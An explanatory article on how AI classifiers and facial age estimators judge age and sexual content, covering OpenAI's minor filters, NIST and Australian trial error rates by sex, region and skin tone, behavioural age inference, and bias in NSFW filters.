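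OpenAI built this filter from one it had made for Sora, its video generator. The *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that the older filter found 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children, or 97.9 per cent, and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic adults, or 2.6 per cent. In the first scenario above, with 10 per cent children and 90 per cent adults, about 80 per cent of its flags would be correct.

Both filters had a precision of about 80 per cent in OpenAI's own tests. Most of the Sora filter's false alarms were drawings of children, which the rule permitted, while most of the later filter's were photographs of adults. OpenAI chose to have the later filter label borderline cases as "child", which may explain part of the change. That should also have raised recall, but recall stayed about the same. Another possible explanation is that the 2025 test set contained more adults who look young.

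OpenAI published no breakdown of the later filter's errors by ethnicity or dress, so readers cannot tell whether the filter mistakes Thai adults for children more often than German adults. In the same document, OpenAI did measure race and skin tone, but only for people in images the model generated, 67 per cent of whom were white.

### Which way to decide a doubtful case

How a service should treat borderline cases depends on the cost of each kind of error. If F is the harm of wrongly flagging an adult and M the harm of missing a minor, flagging does less expected harm whenever the probability p that the person is a minor satisfies

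p > F / (F + M).

A service that considers missing a minor nine times as bad as wrongly flagging an adult should flag an image when the estimated probability that the person is a minor reaches 10 per cent. The threshold rises to 75 per cent if the service considers a false flag three times as bad as a miss.

When OpenAI's upload filter wrongly flagged a picture, the immediate result was that the user could not edit it. At Facebook, a moderator's decision could lead to a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes likely crimes to the police. The New York Times article *Adults or Sexually Abused Minors?* (Keller, 2022) reports that Facebook's owner, Meta, told moderators to "err on the side of an adult" when unsure, because it worried about false accusations. PetaPixel's *Two Separate Reports Scrutinize Facebook’s Policies and Algorithm*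 (2022) contrasts this with the practice at Apple, Snap and TikTok, and notes that some moderators objected. The Independent adds that former moderators said too many mistaken reports would hurt their performance reviews, which would make them more likely to classify doubtful cases as adults.

A misleading cue causes more adults to be wrongly flagged when the threshold is cautious. In country B from the earlier example, an adult student's face alone might suggest a 5 per cent chance of being a minor. Uniforms are twice as common among minors as among adults there, so if the student is wearing one, the correct estimate is just under 10 per cent. A model from country A, where uniforms are 40 times as common among minors, would estimate 68 per cent. A service with a threshold of 10 per cent would flag the student only because of the model's wrong association. Raising the threshold to 75 per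 cent would prevent this, but the service would then miss many minors whose faces leave some doubt about their age.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has since published less about mistakes on adults. In the March 2025 document, it reported that the whole system handled 99.3 per cent of permitted requests without a wrongful refusal, on prompts meant to resemble ordinary use. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) gives similar figures for six kinds of content, from 94.6 per cent for self-harm to 99.1 per cent for extremism and hate. None of the six categories covers minors, even though Sora 2 applies tighter limits to later videos whenever a classifier finds a possible minor in an uploaded picture.

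OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The share that led to a forbidden image the safeguards would not have blocked was 1.09 per cent for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and 1.41 per cent for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, the two models in the release, compared with 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0. OpenAI found none of these differences statistically significant. It does not report how often harmless requests were wrongly blocked, which makes the results hard to judge, because a system that refused every request would score 0 per cent.

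OpenAI also lists results for sexual content, hate, violence and other categories, but none specifically for minors. It says it runs several sets of tests for "higher-risk categories around minors" but does not give their results. OpenAI has continued to improve its image classifiers since 2025, so the one-in-five error rate for adults may well be out of date.

### Drawn characters

For drawings, a classifier may have to judge both the character's age and the style of the picture. In 2024, OpenAI's rule for uploads to Sora rejected realistic images of children but allowed cartoons, animation and sketches of them, as long as these were not sexual. The filter wrongly flagged 323 of 1,050 fictional children, or 31 per cent, but only 7 of 965 fictional adults. Given this difference, it evidently detected signs of age in drawings, but it either failed to recognise that some pictures of children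 were fictional or gave that fact too little weight.

Kireev and colleagues used a different rule, under which any cartoon or statue counts as a child if it looks under 18. Flagging a harmless cartoon of a schoolboy would therefore be an error for the Sora filter but correct for a detector in their test. Kireev and colleagues also cite a study of 980 faces from illustrated children's books, in which Szasz and colleagues found that estimators built for photographs are less suited to drawings.

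Some cartoonists give characters of all ages large eyes and rounded faces, so a character who is 30 in the story may look 15 to someone unfamiliar with the style. An apparent-age rule ignores the character's age in the story. OpenAI does not specify in its description of the Sora rule what determines such a character's age, and it does not separate its test results by drawing style. The low error rate on fictional adults is weak evidence about such characters because the 965 pictures may have included few of them.

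### How well experts judge age from pictures

Human reviewers may not be able to correct a classifier's mistakes about people near 18, because even experts struggle to judge age in that range. Cattaneo, Ritz-Timme and colleagues tested experts who assess images for courts and reported major uncertainty about whether physically mature people were above or below 18 (*The difficult issue of age assessment on pedo-pornographic material*, 2009). Kloess and colleagues describe a test in which forensic pathologists, paediatricians and gynaecologists did no better than lay people.

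Using physical maturity as a proxy for age is one source of error. The Tanner stages, named after the paediatrician James Tanner, divide puberty into five steps. Doctors use them to follow a patient's development, and The Independent reports that Facebook and other technology companies used them to judge age in images. In a 1998 letter in the journal *Pediatrics*, Tanner and the endocrinologist Arlan Rosenbloom objected to the "misuse" of the stages to estimate a person's age in years.

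People reach the stages of development at different ages, and some never show every sign of the last one, so adults can look less mature than the scale would suggest. Rosenbloom and colleagues later examined 547 published photographs of adult models and concluded, as Reuters Health reported, that a common way of judging maturity may not be good enough for criminal trials. Rosenbloom was concerned that courts were convicting people over legal pictures of adults, the same kind of error a classifier makes when it blocks legal images.

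The scale also comes from a narrow population. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, the accepted standards relied partly on a 1969 study of 192 white girls from a British orphanage. A 1997 study of more than 17,000 American girls found that they reached the second stage much earlier than those standards implied, at an average age of 8.9 years for African-American girls and 10.0 for white girls. A reviewer who applied the British ages to an American girl would tend to overestimate her age, especially if she was African-American.

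Assigning the stage is unreliable even when a doctor examines the patient in person. *Skeletal Maturity Assessment in Pediatric ACL-Reconstruction* (2025), a review of knee surgery in children, reports that surgeons' accuracy was under 60 per cent and was worst for the middle stage. A reviewer with one photograph has less information and must also convert the stage into an age.

The facial proportions typical of an age may also differ between populations, even within Europe. In *Can facial proportions taken from images be of use for ageing*, Cattaneo, Obertovà and colleagues measured faces in photographs from Germany, Italy and Lithuania and used the proportions to sort people into age groups. They placed 60.3 per cent correctly when they pooled the three countries. When they analysed each country separately, the figure rose to 69.4 per cent for Lithuania, 69.9 for Germany and 80.5 for Italy.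 However, this was only a pilot study, and a formula fitted to a smaller group often looks more accurate than it is. A later, larger study, *Towards a method for determining age ranges from faces of juveniles*, used about 1,900 frontal photographs, all of people it classed as "Caucasoid", so its measurements can't show whether the method works for anyone else.

### Adultification

People can also overestimate minors' ages, and they do so more for some groups. "Adultification" is the tendency to see Black children, especially girls, as more mature than white children of the same age. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) cites experiments by Goff and colleagues (2014), which found that people more often overestimated the ages of Black children and were less likely to see them as innocent. If a filter for minors had this bias, it would under-block,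 because it would pass some Black girls as adults.

Castleman and Korolova looked for the same pattern in four image generators. They asked each one for pictures of Black and white girls in dresses, with a stated age of 10, 14 or 18, and collected 360 pictures from each. They then recruited 192 people in the United States to estimate the ages, with six estimates for each picture. The table shows how many years older the Black girls looked, on average, than the white girls. A minus sign means they looked younger, and an asterisk marks differences that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

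| Stated age | Meta | Playground | Stable Diffusion | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −1.2* | −0.4 |
| 14 | +1.2* | +0.8 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| 18 | +2.2* | +3.5* | +2.5* | −0.5 |

Castleman and Korolova conclude that two of the four generators, Meta's and Playground, show adultification. They do not count Stable Diffusion as consistent because it made Black girls look older at 18 but younger at 10, and FLUX shows no significant difference at any age. The largest differences are at 18, where looking older would not change a filter's decision because the person is already an adult. The most relevant result for a filter is the 1.2-year difference for Meta's generator at 14, though it would matter mainly for girls who already look close to 18.

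The result depends on human age estimates, which may themselves be biased. If the raters shared the bias that Goff and colleagues describe, they would have judged some Black girls to be older even where the generator had drawn both groups alike. Clothing may also have contributed, because the raters found the Black girls' outfits more revealing in pictures from the same two generators, and people may take revealing clothes as a sign of age.

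The study tests generators, so it doesn't show whether filters have the same bias. A generator that draws Black girls as older may have learned the association from web pictures similar to those used to train classifiers, but a filter could have a different bias or none. In the Sora document, OpenAI acknowledges that age models may systematically underestimate the ages of people from certain racial groups, but doesn't say which groups. That error would cause a filter to block too many images of adults, whereas adultification would cause it to miss images of minors.

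Overall recall could hide either problem. OpenAI's 2025 filter missed about 33 of 1,113 pictures of children, for a published recall of 97 per cent. If 100 of those pictures had shown Black girls and the filter had missed ten of them, its recall would have been 90 per cent for that group and 98 per cent for the other children, with the same overall figure.

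## Estimating how old a user is, from a selfie and from behaviour

A service can estimate the age of a user, rather than of someone in a picture, by asking for a clear selfie. It can also infer the user's age from how they use the account, which requires no picture.

### How a face becomes an age

An age estimator finds the face in a photograph, crops the picture around it and feeds the crop to a neural network, which estimates the person's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure. Developers train the network on photographs of people whose ages are on record, adjusting it until its estimates are close to the recorded ages. The estimator needs only one photograph and does not need the person's name. Face recognition requires different training because it has to decide whether two photographs show the same person.

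When a face is ambiguous, a network trained to minimise squared error estimates the average age of the people in its training data who look like the user. Suppose a certain kind of face is equally common among 16-year-olds and 24-year-olds, but the training data contain three times as many 24-year-olds. The estimate is then (16 + 3 × 24) / 4 = 22. A network trained mostly on adults will therefore tend to overestimate the ages of minors, especially if the picture is blurred or the kind of face is unfamiliar.

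Estimates also vary with things that have little to do with ageing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests estimators from many developers on millions of government photographs. Its report *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024; tables updated August 2025) also gives results for 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself nearly every day since 2000. From one day to the next, the estimates of his age changed by one to three years on average, depending on the algorithm. Between 2009 and 2015 Kalina used one camera model and a very consistent pose, so the likely causes are clothing, hair, lighting and sensor noise.

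The six algorithms in the report's first edition also overestimated Kalina's age in almost every picture, often by about five years. Hanaoka and colleagues do not know why, but they raise the possibility that the algorithms use information from outside the face. If so, even a system that receives only a selfie could depend on a collar, a head covering or the room behind the user. In a separate one-minute video of one of the researchers, estimates tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

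### What the average error hides

The usual measure of an estimator is its mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and the true age:

MAE = (|e₁ − a₁| + |e₂ − a₂| + … + |eₙ − aₙ|) / n

where e is the estimate for each person, a the true age and n the number of people. The formula ignores whether an estimate is too high or too low, and whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated in a few people. Imagine ten 17-year-olds. One estimator places all of them at 14. Another gets seven exactly right and places the other three at 27. Both have a mean absolute error of three years, but only the second would let minors into a service for adults.

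On photographs from US immigration offices, age-estimation algorithms from Neurotechnology and ROC had the same mean absolute error, 3.2 years, for people aged 18 to 24. But Neurotechnology's algorithm estimated that 15.7 per cent of boys aged 14 to 17 were 25 or over, compared with 1.3 per cent for ROC's. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore advise against using average error to judge whether an estimator can enforce an age limit.

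The average error also depends on who is in the test. For the most accurate algorithm on a set of Mexican visa photographs, it was about four months for babies under one and 3.5 years for 30-year-olds, so a test with many small children makes an estimator look more accurate. Picture quality also affects the error. For 18-to-24-year-olds, one of Yoti's algorithms had an average error of 3.3 years on the office photographs and 4.3 years on webcam pictures taken at the border.

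Estimators have improved, though. NIST tested them on the same visa photographs in 2014 and 2024, and the lowest average error fell from 4.3 years to 3.1.

### What a buffer does to young adults

Age estimates are often wrong by several years, so a service that admits only adults usually sets its threshold above 18, much as some shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. If the threshold is 25, users with an estimate of 25 or more get in, and the rest have to prove their age in another way.

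Hanaoka and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off at different thresholds. The table gives their results for one of the most accurate algorithms, from Regula. The share of minors passed covers ages 13 to 17, with less weight on the younger ages. The share of adults challenged gives equal weight to every year of age from 18 to 71. The last column shows calculated results for a perfect estimator under the same weighting.

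| Pass if the estimate is at least | Minors passed | Adults challenged | Adults challenged by a perfect estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 24.1% |

Raising the threshold from 22 to 25 removes most of the remaining mistakes about minors, but nearly twice as many adults face a second check. Better technology would hardly reduce that number, because even a perfect estimator would challenge everyone from 18 to 24. Few services have users spread evenly up to the age of 71. If a service's adult users were spread evenly between 18 and 34, a perfect estimator at that threshold would challenge 41 per cent of them.

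The buffer also changes which adults are affected by the estimator's errors. A 28-year-old whose age is estimated at 23 passes a threshold of 18, but has to show proof of age if the threshold is 25. If an estimator places members of some group three years too young on average, a typical member will be asked for proof until about 28, while other people stop being asked at 25.

Minors just below the age limit are the most likely to be misjudged as old enough. Averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth, Regula's algorithm estimated that 0.1 per cent of 14-year-olds were 25 or over, compared with 2.4 per cent of 17-year-olds.

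### Sex and region of birth

Girls are more likely than boys to pass as adults. In the August 2025 tables, 30 of the 33 algorithms estimated that a larger share of girls than boys aged 14 to 17 were 25 or over. The next table shows results for 17-year-olds from the same office photographs, for one algorithm from each of five developers.

| Share of 17-year-olds placed at 25 or over | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
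|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Innovatrics | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Yoti | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Dermalog | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5.4% | 6% |
| Neurotechnology | 8% | 26% | 14% | 12% | 37% | 6% |

Innovatrics's algorithm had an average error of 2.3 years on the office photographs of young adults, the second lowest of the 33 algorithms, but it still passed about one in six girls born in East Africa. The margin of error on that share is four percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap. The pattern varies by developer. Dermalog's algorithm did worst on girls from Eastern Europe, and Neurotechnology's did worst on boys from East Asia. Among 17-year-old boys, 23 of the 33 algorithms passed a larger share of those born in West Africa than of those born in any of the other five regions tested.

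Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity because the government records contain no better information. They chose not to measure skin tone from the pictures, arguing that an algorithm can react to many other features that vary between populations, such as cheekbones, eyebrows and jaw shape.

The recorded ages may also be wrong for some of these people. NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026), a report card on a later algorithm, lists the East African countries as Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania. Where parents did not register a birth, officials may have assigned the date in the immigration file, so part of the measured error for East Africans could come from the records. This is an inference, and it would not easily explain why most algorithms did so much worse on East African girls than on boys.

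Newer algorithms have narrowed some of the gaps. According to *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, Biometric Update's trade report on the May 2026 results, Innovatrics brought its average error for East African men and women below 3.5 years, above which NIST colours a result yellow. Cognitec reduced its average error for East African women. With a threshold of 25, Dermalog passed the lowest share of minors, 1.7 per cent. The August 2025 tables contain lower figures for that threshold, so the two sets of results probably cover different ages or photographs.

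An algorithm from Onfido wrongly placed 6.0 per cent of women and 12.8 per cent of men below the age threshold, the lowest and second-lowest rates NIST had recorded. This difference would fit the results for minors. If age estimates are higher for female faces, fewer adult women have to prove their age, but more underage girls pass the check.

A service cannot choose an age estimator by its overall rank alone, because the ranking depends on how the estimator is used. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* that the rankings change with the weight given to each age, the demographic group, the image resolution and the threshold.

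### Skin tone in the Australian trial

Before Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on large social media platforms, its government paid for a test of the available age checks. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation* (2025) grouped its subjects by the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological scale that classifies skin by its reaction to sunlight. The mean absolute error of the age estimates was 2.55 years for the two lightest types, 2.60 for the two in the middle and 3.01 for the two darkest. Only about a tenth of the samples came from people with the darkest skin.

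The trial used the four-fifths rule from American employment law to judge whether the gap was acceptable. Under that rule, regulators treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. The trial divided each group's average error by the mean for all three groups, 2.72 years, and accepted any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. The darkest-skinned group's ratio was 1.11, so the trial found "no significant evidence of adverse impact or systemic disparity".

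Comparing the darkest group with the mean made the gap look smaller, because that group's own result is part of the mean. Its error was 18 per cent larger than the lightest group's, which would still pass the employment rule. A larger problem is that the rule compares outcomes, such as who gets hired, while the trial compared average errors. A modest difference in average error can produce a large difference in who gets through.

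If the errors in each group follow a bell curve centred on the true age, the average error of 2.55 years for the lightest skin corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.2 years, and the average of 3.01 for the darkest corresponds to 3.8. With a threshold of 18, an estimator would then pass 38 per cent of 17-year-olds with the lightest skin and 40 per cent of those with the darkest. With a threshold of 25, it would pass 0.6 and 1.7 per cent. The higher threshold protects both groups, but 17-year-olds with the darkest skin would be almost three times as likely to pass as those with the lightest, even though the average errors satisfy the trial's test. The real curves may have a different shape, and the trial's report does not show how many minors of each skin tone passed.

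Elsewhere, the same report notes more false positives, meaning people passed as old enough when they were not, among users with darker skin. It also reports lower accuracy for "non-Caucasian users" and for women and girls close to the age limits. It found no statistically significant disadvantage for First Nations people, but says its samples were too small to rule one out. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that The Guardian later analysed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or South-East Asian background. This makes young people from these groups more likely to pass as over the limit, and older ones more likely to be wrongly restricted.

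According to the trial, the gap arises because darker skin reflects less light, so the camera records less detail, and because training data contain too few people with dark skin. The first cause would make poor lighting worsen age estimates more for people with darker skin. Neither cause explains the results for South-East Asian users very well, and differences in facial features between populations may contribute to those results.

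Estimators were unreliable near the age limit for everybody. In its test with a limit of 16, the Age Assurance Technology Trial pooled results from six providers, excluding two with consistently poor results. The six providers' estimators passed 73 per cent of 15-year-olds and 59 per cent of 14-year-olds. They wrongly rejected 13.9 per cent of 16-year-olds according to the table of results, or 8.5 per cent according to the text. An estimator with the same average error but no tendency to overestimate would pass about 45 per cent of 15-year-olds, so these estimators seem to have overestimated ages.

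### When the error costs a child protection

A person who fails an age estimate in a shop or on a website can show a document instead. The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, plans to use facial age estimation on asylum seekers, many of whom have no reliable document. An adult who passes as a child may end up living among children, while a child whom officials treat as an adult can end up in a hotel or detention centre with unrelated adults, without a social worker or a school place.

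Until now officials have relied on appearance and behaviour for the first decision. Under their guidance, they should treat someone who claims to be a child as an adult only if both suggest very strongly that the person is significantly over 18. In July 2025 Angela Eagle, then the minister responsible for asylum, told Parliament that facial estimation was the most cost-effective way to improve on this. She said it could give results much faster than X-rays or MRI scans, at a fraction of the cost and without a medical procedure. Officials who doubted someone's claimed age could check their judgement against the estimate.

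The government has a point that human observers are also poor at judging ages near 18, and an estimator at least has a measurable error rate. But that rate has to hold for the people being assessed. Human Rights Watch objected that malnutrition, dehydration, lack of sleep and salt water on a sea crossing can change a child's face in ways the software does not account for. The Refugee Council, a British charity, warned that officials already place too many children with adults, and doubted that the technology was accurate and fair enough to help.

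NIST's results support part of the objection. Error varies with region of birth, and some algorithms make many more mistakes on people from the regions that include Sudan, Somalia, Afghanistan and Vietnam than on Eastern Europeans. People from all four countries seek asylum in Britain. Accuracy also falls when photographs are poor. NIST did not measure the effect of hunger or exhaustion, so that part of the objection remains plausible but untested. Testing it would be difficult because it requires photographs of recently arrived children labelled with their true ages, which are unknown in the disputed cases.

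A buffer works differently in this setting. If officials treated people as adults only when the estimate was 25 or over, most children would not be mistaken for adults, but many young adults would get a child's protection until a fuller assessment. If the threshold were 18, officials would treat a large share of 17-year-olds as adults. The estimate would also influence officials' own judgement. An official who is unsure and sees an estimate of 22 may stop doubting that the person is an adult, even if the estimator is often wrong by five years for people from that region.

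### Inferring age from behaviour

Most users never take a selfie for an age check. According to the Age Assurance Technology Trial, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, asks for a facial age estimate when someone tries to change their date of birth. To decide which accounts to suspect, a service can use a model that runs on ordinary activity, which the trial calls age inference. The trial's separate volume on this method, *Age Inference*, covers, among other subjects, people with few identity documents or a short digital history, for whom the model has less data to work with.

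In a May 2026 post and a July correction, Meta listed several signals of age: birthday posts, mentions of school grades, height or bone structure, and general visual patterns. The Associated Press added hours of use and friends to that list in September. When YouTube announced its own system in July 2025, it listed the kinds of videos a person searches for and watches, and how long the account has existed. The table below also includes OpenAI's signals, described earlier.

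| Signal | Named by | What it assumes | Whom it could misjudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday posts | Meta | the celebrated date and age match the true ones | a refugee with an assigned birthday |
| School grade | Meta | each grade has one age | an adult who returned to school |
| Height or bone structure | Meta | people grow alike everywhere | a short adult |
| General visual patterns | Meta | teenagers' pictures look alike everywhere | a university student in uniform |
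| Hours of use | Associated Press, OpenAI | schools and jobs keep standard hours | a pupil in an afternoon shift |
| Friends | Associated Press | people befriend their own age group | a teenager whose contacts are relatives |
| Topics and videos | OpenAI, YouTube | interests change with age, and one person uses the account | a parent who lends a phone to a child |
| Age of the account | OpenAI, YouTube | adults went online years ago | an adult with a first phone |

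Several of these rows rest on well-documented facts about people. The claim that these facts cause errors in Meta's, OpenAI's or YouTube's models is an inference, because a model may give a weak signal little weight or correct it with another signal.

### Birthdays and school years

A post congratulating someone on turning 15 is among the best evidence of age a model can get, and families in much of Latin America celebrate a girl's fifteenth birthday with a large, recognisable party. But this signal only works if the person's birthday is known. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated in 2024 that about 150 million children under five had not had their births registered. Immigration authorities have long assigned 1 January as the birthday of refugees who have no recorded date of birth, and the year is often a guess as well.

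If an official guessed two years too high, a 16-year-old is recorded as 18 on every later form, and their birthday posts will match the forms. The model then has two signals that seem to confirm each other but come from the same guess. People who invent a date of birth may also choose 1 January, so a model could learn, without anyone intending it, to treat that date as suspicious and give honest refugees extra checks. It is unknown whether any of the three companies' models does this.

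A user's stated age can mislead even when their birth date is right. In South Korea's traditional system, a baby is one year old at birth and everyone gains a year on 1 January. The country dropped this system for most official purposes in June 2023, but people may still use it among friends. Someone who posts that they are 18 under this system is 16 or 17 by the international count, so a model that doesn't account for the difference would classify a minor as an adult.

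School grades are also an unreliable cue for age. "Year 10" in England means ages 14 and 15, while tenth grade in the United States usually means 15 and 16. A model can learn this difference if it is given the user's country. It is harder to correct for pupils who started late, repeated years or missed some because of war, since their grade understates their age and the country alone doesn't show by how much. An adult finishing secondary school at 20 may write about homework, teachers and exams just as a 16-year-old does. Mistaking such adults for minors would lead to over-blocking, most often where interrupted schooling is common.

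### Height and the look of a picture

There is strong evidence that height is not a reliable sign of age worldwide. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, the NCD Risk Factor Collaboration compared the heights of school-aged children and adolescents in 200 countries and territories. The average 19-year-old woman in Guatemala or Bangladesh was about as tall as the average 11-year-old girl in the Netherlands. Among 19-year-old men, too, average height differed by about 20 centimetres between the tallest and shortest countries.

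If a model learned from Dutch pictures that people about 150 centimetres tall are children, it would mistake many Guatemalan women for children. If it learned from Guatemalan pictures, it would mistake tall Dutch children for adults. Photographs also rarely show height directly, so the model has to compare the person with a door, a table or other people, and those vary between countries too. Meta has not made public how much weight its model gives to height, so the size of the effect is unknown.

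Bone structure is hard to judge from a photograph, which shows only the outline of the body and face. Like the Tanner stages, it is also an imprecise guide to age, because people mature at different ages.

"General visual patterns" could include any of the picture cues discussed so far, such as uniforms, classrooms and bedrooms, so the phrase gives an outside auditor little to test. If the patterns include uniforms, the model could mistake Thai university students for schoolgirls. This failure is inferred, since Meta's description does not show that the model uses clothes.

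### Hours, friends and shared phones

Estimating age from hours of use relies on an assumed daily timetable. A model could learn that minors are inactive on weekday mornings and return in the afternoon, but in parts of Brazil, schools teach in morning, afternoon and evening shifts. A pupil who attends in the afternoon has the free mornings that the model associates with adults. School holidays also change the pattern at different times of year, since the long summer break falls in December and January in Australia and in July and August in much of Europe. An adult who works nights, sleeps until three in the afternoon and then goes online has roughly the same hours of use as a schoolchild. The school shifts and holiday dates are facts, but the resulting errors are inferred.

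Friends' ages are probably a more robust signal, because people everywhere tend to spend time with others their own age. This signal will be weakest for people whose online contacts are mainly family. A teenager who uses an account to keep in touch with aunts, uncles and cousins abroad may look older than one whose contacts are classmates. A teacher or youth coach may look younger than other adults.

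Any age estimate based on account activity assumes that one person uses the account. In a 2018 study, Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues interviewed women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh and found that they often shared their phones with children and other relatives, as their families expected. If a mother's account shows cartoons in the afternoon and recipes in the evening, a model has to assign one age to two people. It might restrict the mother because of the child's viewing, or give the child an adult's settings because of the mother's. Which of these errors is more common has not been documented.

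Account age can be a misleading cue to a user's age in countries where many adults have only recently come online. Suppose a fifth of users are minors in each of two countries. In the first, 60 per cent of minors and 10 per cent of adults have an account less than two years old, so a new account has a 60 per cent chance of belonging to a minor. In the second, 80 per cent of minors and 40 per cent of adults have a new account, so the chance is only 33 per cent. A model from the first country that restricted every new account would restrict 40 per cent of adults in the second.

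Several weak signals can still give a good estimate together if their errors are unrelated. For a recent refugee, the errors may be related, because the assigned birthday, late schooling, new account and network of relatives all follow from the same history. Adding signals may then make the model more confident without making it more accurate.

### The accuracy limits in Meta's settlement

In a legal settlement in August 2026, Meta accepted limits on the error rate of its age checks. Trade reports put the limits at 3 per cent for users aged 13 to 15 and 10 per cent for those aged 16 and 17. The reports use "false positive" to mean a minor whom the system passes as an adult, so both limits apply to under-blocking.

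Neither figure applies separately to each ethnic group or country, so a system could meet both and still fail one group badly. In NIST's tables, the Innovatrics algorithm with a threshold of 25 passed 4.8 per cent of 17-year-olds on average across both sexes and all six regions, well under 10 per cent, but it passed 17 per cent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa. The algorithm is only an illustration, as it has no known role in the settlement.

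The two figures do not limit how often adults are mistaken for minors either. A system that treated every user as a minor would meet both perfectly. Meta has a commercial reason not to go that far, because it earns less from restricted accounts, but a company close to the limit has an incentive to classify more users as minors. Most of the adults wrongly restricted as a result would be those whose appearance or behaviour its model associates with teenagers.

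Checking compliance also requires knowing users' true ages. These are easiest to get for people who have proved their age with a document, but a measurement based on them could entirely miss the errors that matter most for unregistered or undocumented users.

### Anthropic's instruction to presume less

What people write to a chat model can also indicate their age. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to adjust its behaviour if there are explicit or implicit indications that it is talking with a minor, and to lean towards age-appropriate responses. It also tells Claude not to make unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive information. A user's mention of being in eighth grade is a much clearer sign than a question about homework, which would hardly be enough under that rule.

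OpenAI, by contrast, gives an account the under-18 version of ChatGPT when its model is unsure of the user's age. Part of the difference may come from the users each company expects. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be at least 18, while OpenAI allows teenagers. The same sign that a user is under 18 is weaker evidence where fewer users are minors.

Anthropic's rule keeps Claude from guessing that adult students, night workers and late learners are minors because of their habits. It also means that a minor who shows only faint signs of being underage will get the answers an adult would. Claude must still decide which signs are inconclusive, and that again depends on knowing what a sign means where the user lives.

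## Skin, dress and female appearance as cues for sexual content

The first automatic filters for sexual images used colour to classify each pixel as skin or not, and blocked a picture if too much of it was skin. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) note in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* that this method's results depended on lighting and skin colour, and that it could mistake people in bikinis, especially larger people, for nudes. Neural networks have since replaced it. They are more accurate, but nobody chooses the cues they use, and some networks react to women's faces.

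### Three ways to score a picture

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three filters that researchers had used to clean training data or check generated images. The filters score images in different ways.

NSFW-CNN is a convolutional neural network, a model that learns small visual patterns such as edges and combines them into larger shapes. Its developer trained the whole network on pictures from the web. It scores each picture from 0 to 1 in five categories: pornography, pornographic cartoons, "sexy" pictures, other drawings and neutral pictures. A picture counts as flagged if its pornography score is above 0.7.

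CLIP-classifier uses CLIP to turn a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A small network supplied by LAION, an organisation that publishes very large collections of web pictures, then converts the embedding into a single score. This network was trained on about 242,000 pictures while CLIP stayed fixed. The threshold is again 0.7.

CLIP-distance needs no training of its own. CLIP also turns text into embeddings, and it places a picture close to text that describes it. The filter stores the embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts and measures how close a picture is to each one:

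similarity = (x · c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖)

where x is the embedding of the picture and c that of the concept. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A picture is flagged if its similarity to any one of the concepts is above the threshold. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with a filter of this kind, which replaced flagged pictures with a black image. Leu and colleagues could not find out what the 17 concepts were.

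A trained filter can learn to rely on any feature that is more common in its sexual training pictures than in its harmless ones. Suppose every training picture shows either a woman or a man, a tenth of the pictures are sexual, and women appear in 90 per cent of the sexual pictures and 40 per cent of the rest. A model that used only the person's sex would estimate a 20 per cent chance that a picture of a woman is sexual, and about 2 per cent for a picture of a man. A distance filter has no such training pictures, but it inherits whatever CLIP associates with the forbidden words.

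### What the filters did with harmless pictures

Leu and colleagues used only collections that they regarded as free of sexual content, so they counted every flag as a false positive. One set contained 11,106 pictures of people from Conceptual Captions, which Google gathered automatically from the web. Another contained 11,628 everyday photographs from COCO. Annotators had labelled the apparent sex and skin tone of the people in both sets, and their apparent age in the Conceptual Captions set. For comparison, the researchers also ran the three filters on 11,685 pictures without people, and these flagged 10, 1 and 131 of them.

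| Share of harmless pictures flagged | NSFW-CNN | CLIP-classifier | CLIP-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, web pictures | 1.2% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| Men, web pictures | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Women, everyday photographs | 0.8% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Men, everyday photographs | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Lighter skin, web pictures | 0.7% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Darker skin, web pictures | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Lighter skin, everyday photographs | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
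| Darker skin, everyday photographs | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Age 0–14, web pictures | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Age 15–29, web pictures | 0.9% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
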